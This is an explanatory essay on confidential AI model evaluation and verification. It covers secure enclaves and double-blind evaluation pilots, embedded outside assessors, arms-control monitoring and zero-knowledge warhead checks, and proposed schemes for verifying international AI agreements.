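The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The user encrypts her connection with this key, so she knows her data goes to the software she has just checked and not to another program on the same machine.

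A matching fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the agreed software let an administrator log in remotely and change the code, its attestation would still be valid. Users therefore need to be able to read the source code and build it in a way that produces exactly the same file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare fingerprints, and one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer for those. In the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, a cloud company could cheat only by colluding with the manufacturer.

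The enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company, but it can also protect two customers from each other. In an old puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. To solve it, one of them starts an enclave with a public program that accepts two numbers, announces whose is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both check the attestation before they send anything. The one who started the enclave can switch it off, but he has no other advantage.

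Testing a model is harder because the programs may be secret as well. The code that runs a model can reveal how the developer built it, and the evaluator's code can reveal what she is looking for. Neither side should approve a program it can't read, because the program might send that side's secrets out. Trask, Messing and colleagues observe that even the most secret program consists of elementary steps that aren't secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. So each side may black out parts of its code if PySyft's tools confirm that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. Each side then reads the rest of the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and it releases the result only to the people they have chosen.

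### From five questions to a commercial model

OpenMined first tried this with two organisations in 2024, working with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as a rehearsal with nothing at stake. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's secret ones. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic could see the evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture.

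With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. The participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%, waiting for the machines to transfer the files, run the test and deliver the results, and the rest reaching agreement. The test put only five questions to a small model, so it is a poor guide to the computing time a full evaluation would need. But the negotiation would hardly be quicker with real secrets, because lawyers and security teams would have more to worry about.

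Two years later, in August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's commercial models, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. In one test, AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

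*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the set-up, was written entirely by people from the organisations that took part. Andrew Trask, the first author of the paper that named the copy problem, is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. The report gives a computing overhead of less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, not from the pilot.

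Neither the announcement nor the technical report includes any scores, so they are evidence that organisations will put real secrets into a shared enclave, but not of how safe the model is. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and marked them. Both sides therefore had input privacy, one of the five capabilities, but AVERI's staff could still copy the model's answers, as users of an ordinary interface can. This hardly matters for a safety test, which has far too few questions for the answers to train a rival model.

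### The trust that remained

The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. AVERI could not inspect some of the code that handled its prompts, and the list of permitted operations could not cover that code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. To make all the code open to inspection, Google's engineers would have had to rebuild the model from publicly available components, which the team decided was too much work for a pilot. The enclave's operating system is open source, but its build uses private signing keys, so outsiders could not rebuild it and get the same file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

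That last point matters because Google also ran the cloud and developed the model being tested. A cloud company that also vouches for the attestation might be able to cheat without the chip manufacturer's help, which the usual defence of enclaves assumes it would need. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and it had little to gain from doing so in a pilot without published scores. For a test that decides whether a model may go on sale, the evaluator would want someone else to check the attestation. Moving to another company's cloud, as in 2024, would also help the evaluator, but it would put Google's weights on a competitor's machines.

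The hardware may not be secure either. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that researchers broke the security guarantees of this kind of enclave in 2025.

Secret questions also don't stop a developer from choosing which model to enter. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the winner would still score about two standard deviations above the average. A developer could do the same with a double-blind test unless the evaluator limited the number of entries. The evaluator would also need proof that customers get the version she tested.

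Larger models will make this testing harder. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would need at least thirteen H100s just to hold them, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that communication between many chips creates new ways for a model's secrets to leak. But in both pilots, people were a bigger obstacle than computing. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort in 2026, and discussion took most of the half hour in 2024. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, agreed to research confidential testing with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

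### Assessors on the inside

In late 2026 two developers tried the less technical approach of letting in outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

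An assessor inside the company can look into something that nobody thought to test, whereas an enclave runs only the programs that both sides approved beforehand. But she learns some of the company's secrets and still knows them when she leaves, which is a good reason to admit only a few assessors. Her own secrets aren't protected either, because the company can see her questions if she tests the model on its ordinary systems.

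The right to redact gives the developer some control over what the public learns. Confidential details and embarrassing ones often appear in the same paragraph, so readers depend on the assessor to object if the developer removes more than it needs to. In a double-blind test, the two sides agree on who will receive the result before either knows what it is.

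## Proving compliance between rival developers and states

Rival states that try to limit each other's weapons or AI start with less goodwill than the two sides in a double-blind evaluation, who both want the test to go ahead. Each state wants proof that the other is keeping its promises, and the most convincing proof comes from closely inspecting the other's bases, factories or data centres. But an inspector can't hand back what she has seen, and her government can go on using it after the agreement has collapsed.

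### Transparency against security

Arms races are costly for both sides, yet states seldom agree to limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason is the difficulty of monitoring an agreement. The monitoring must be likely to expose cheating without giving the other side too great a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

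Their model makes the first condition exact. Suppose that a state which arms in secret has a probability λ of succeeding within a given period. Arming costs it k, and success leaves it better off by G than discovery would. The other side detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Compared with an arms race, the agreement saves the two sides S in total, which is the most a cheat can stand to lose. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, an agreement without inspections can hold if

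[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With λ = 0.1, G = 60, k = 1 and S = 20, τ must be at least 1/6. The states don't need inspectors if spies and satellites would catch one attempt in five, but they do if spies and satellites would catch only one in twenty. In that case, the agreement depends on what else the inspectors would see.

In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Exposing this weakness would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. After the Gulf War, according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

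Officials can also use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections to inspections had more to do with bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. That conclusion helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. It went on to devise a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

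In *Security without Dystopia*, Eric Drexler lists three cases in which Washington and Moscow agreed to reveal some things and hide the rest. They let each other fly surveillance aircraft over military sites, with limits on the number of flights, their timing and their cameras. They admitted inspectors to missile sites and factories, but limited how often the inspectors came and where they could go. They also left their missile silos visible to satellites. Drexler describes all three as agreements with the Soviet Union, but Moscow signed the Open Skies Treaty, which covered the flights, in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Neither side could control what the other did with its photographs, so each relied on limiting what the cameras could record.

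### Checking a warhead without measuring it

Future treaties may also cover warheads in storage. An inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead works. Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", a machine that measures the warhead, analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the machine keeps no copy of the data, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged the light.

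Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed in 2012 that nobody should record the secret in the first place. Trask and colleagues cite this line of research as a case of cryptography helping another field. The three published a refined version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors, which count the neutrons that arrive. By themselves, the counts would form a picture of the design. So the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the expected count, which is the number that brings a genuine warhead's total up to an agreed maximum. With a maximum of 5,000, two of the detectors might work like this:

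| Detector behind | Count expected from a genuine warhead | Preload | Final reading, genuine warhead | Final reading, altered object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edge | 4,100 | 900 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The centre | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

A genuine warhead gives a total of about 5,000 neutrons at every detector, so the inspector sees a flat image that would look the same for any design. The altered object lets 500 extra neutrons through its centre. Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation of about 71 for a count of 5,000, so an excess of 500 stands out. The preloads have to vary at random too. If the host always preloaded exactly 3,200, only the other 1,800 would fluctuate, and an inspector who repeated the test could work out the hidden count from the size of the fluctuations.

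The host could still preload the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead she knows is real and chooses at random which preloaded array goes with which object. A host who has prepared one array for a fake has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Glaser (2015) rounds the resulting confidence to 95%.

The inspector must still trust the reference warhead, because if it is a dummy, the test shows only that two dummies match. She could reduce this risk by choosing the warhead herself from a missile on active duty. She must also trust the detectors, which would probably stay with the host between inspections. The host takes a risk too, because any mismatch reveals something about how the two objects differ. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports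 a laboratory demonstration using detectors without electronics, which leaves fewer places to hide a recording.

### What an AI agreement would have to prove

A warhead test compares two objects in the same room, whereas an agreement on AI might require proof of what thousands of chips did over many months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model and check compliance partly by tracking AI chips. Other agreements might concern which model a developer trained or which tests it ran.

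| Claim to prove | Evidence that would help settle it | What the other side might copy |
|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed below a limit on computation | Chip records and training code | Training methods |
| The developer trained this model on the declared data | Data, code and saved versions of the model | Data, code and weights |
| The model passed the agreed tests | The model and the tests | Weights and test questions |
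| Nobody has an undeclared large data centre | Chip sales, satellite images and intelligence | Locations of sites, intelligence sources |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks. Verifiers must establish that the declared computing happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the violation that verifiers were least likely to notice. If they would catch three kinds of violation 95% of the time but the fourth only 40%, the whole system is about 40% reliable.

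Verifiers can check a training run by repeating only parts of it. The developer can save the model at intervals, and a computer that both sides trust can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches and compare the results with the saved versions. Shavit's early proposal from 2023, on which Baker and colleagues build, also relied on sampling. It concentrated on large-scale computing because sampling is likely to miss small violations. If 1% of the stretches were false, repeating 300 of them would expose at least one with a probability of 95%. If only one stretch in 10,000 were false, the probability would be 3%. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their scope to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

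Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of verifying an agreement: security features in AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Many of the technical tools don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attack, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round them until research makes substantial progress.

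### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to examine a rival's computing without receiving its files:

1. The state that has to prove its compliance runs its AI work in its own data centre. Hardware there computes a cryptographic commitment to the code, data and weights, a short string that reveals nothing about them but prevents the state from substituting other files later.
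2. The state then sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. The neutral data centre checks the files against the commitments.
4. The other side's secret tests run on the files, and only the results leave the building.

The commitments could come from the enclave features of existing chips or from new devices that record commitments to all network traffic. Harack and colleagues also estimate which agreements states could verify now and which after five years of serious effort.

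| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Five years of work would barely change the prospects for sharing knowledge, because the recipient would still end up with a copy. It would also do little for promises about weapons. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work.

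The estimate for data centres may be optimistic. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy the network devices in as little as several months, but they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and time of doing so at scale. The neutral data centre would also be a tempting target because it would hold both sides' secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to trust them with state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

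*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development deliberately and asks the American government to support work on them. Some of this work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of AI chips and repeats their computations. Amodo makes such hardware, so it has an interest in promoting it. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures.

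### From the audited model to the deployed one

A customer may want to know whether the model answering her is the one that passed an audit. Bluemke and colleagues proposed in 2023 a trusted registry of models, audits and findings. An auditor could enter a fingerprint of the weights she tested, and the company could supply cryptographic evidence that each answer came from a model with that fingerprint. Customers would not need to see the weights. Bluemke and colleagues also want evidence that the model received the expected input, so a customer can be sure it answered the question she asked.

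A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the same, but the company may have changed the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that such changes can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to examine whole companies and keep monitoring them, and they propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more confidential information. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

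Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Rival states would probably need something close to level 4, because each would have to allow that the other might be trying to deceive it.

### The case for inspectors

Even with better cryptography, auditors would also need to interview staff and read records of how a company makes decisions to reach level 4. A cryptographic proof can settle only a precisely stated claim, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as a limit on training computation may not capture the harm that governments want to prevent. An inspector can notice a danger that the rule's writers overlooked. People also have to search for undeclared data centres, because a proof about one computation can't show that no other took place elsewhere.

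Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor with full access who reports only whether a state is complying. This would remove the trade-off between transparency and security if both states could trust the monitor, but the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected Iraq. This is another case of the recursive oversight problem. Harack prefers code to human inspectors because both sides can check beforehand what a program will store. Harack and colleagues accept that states could set up inspections and interviews comparatively quickly, but they don't think an agreement should depend on them alone.

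Their caution makes most sense for model weights, because a single leak is enough to give a rival a working copy. It makes less sense for the search for hidden data centres, where inspectors mainly need to know where the sites are and what they contain. There is a precedent for sharing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
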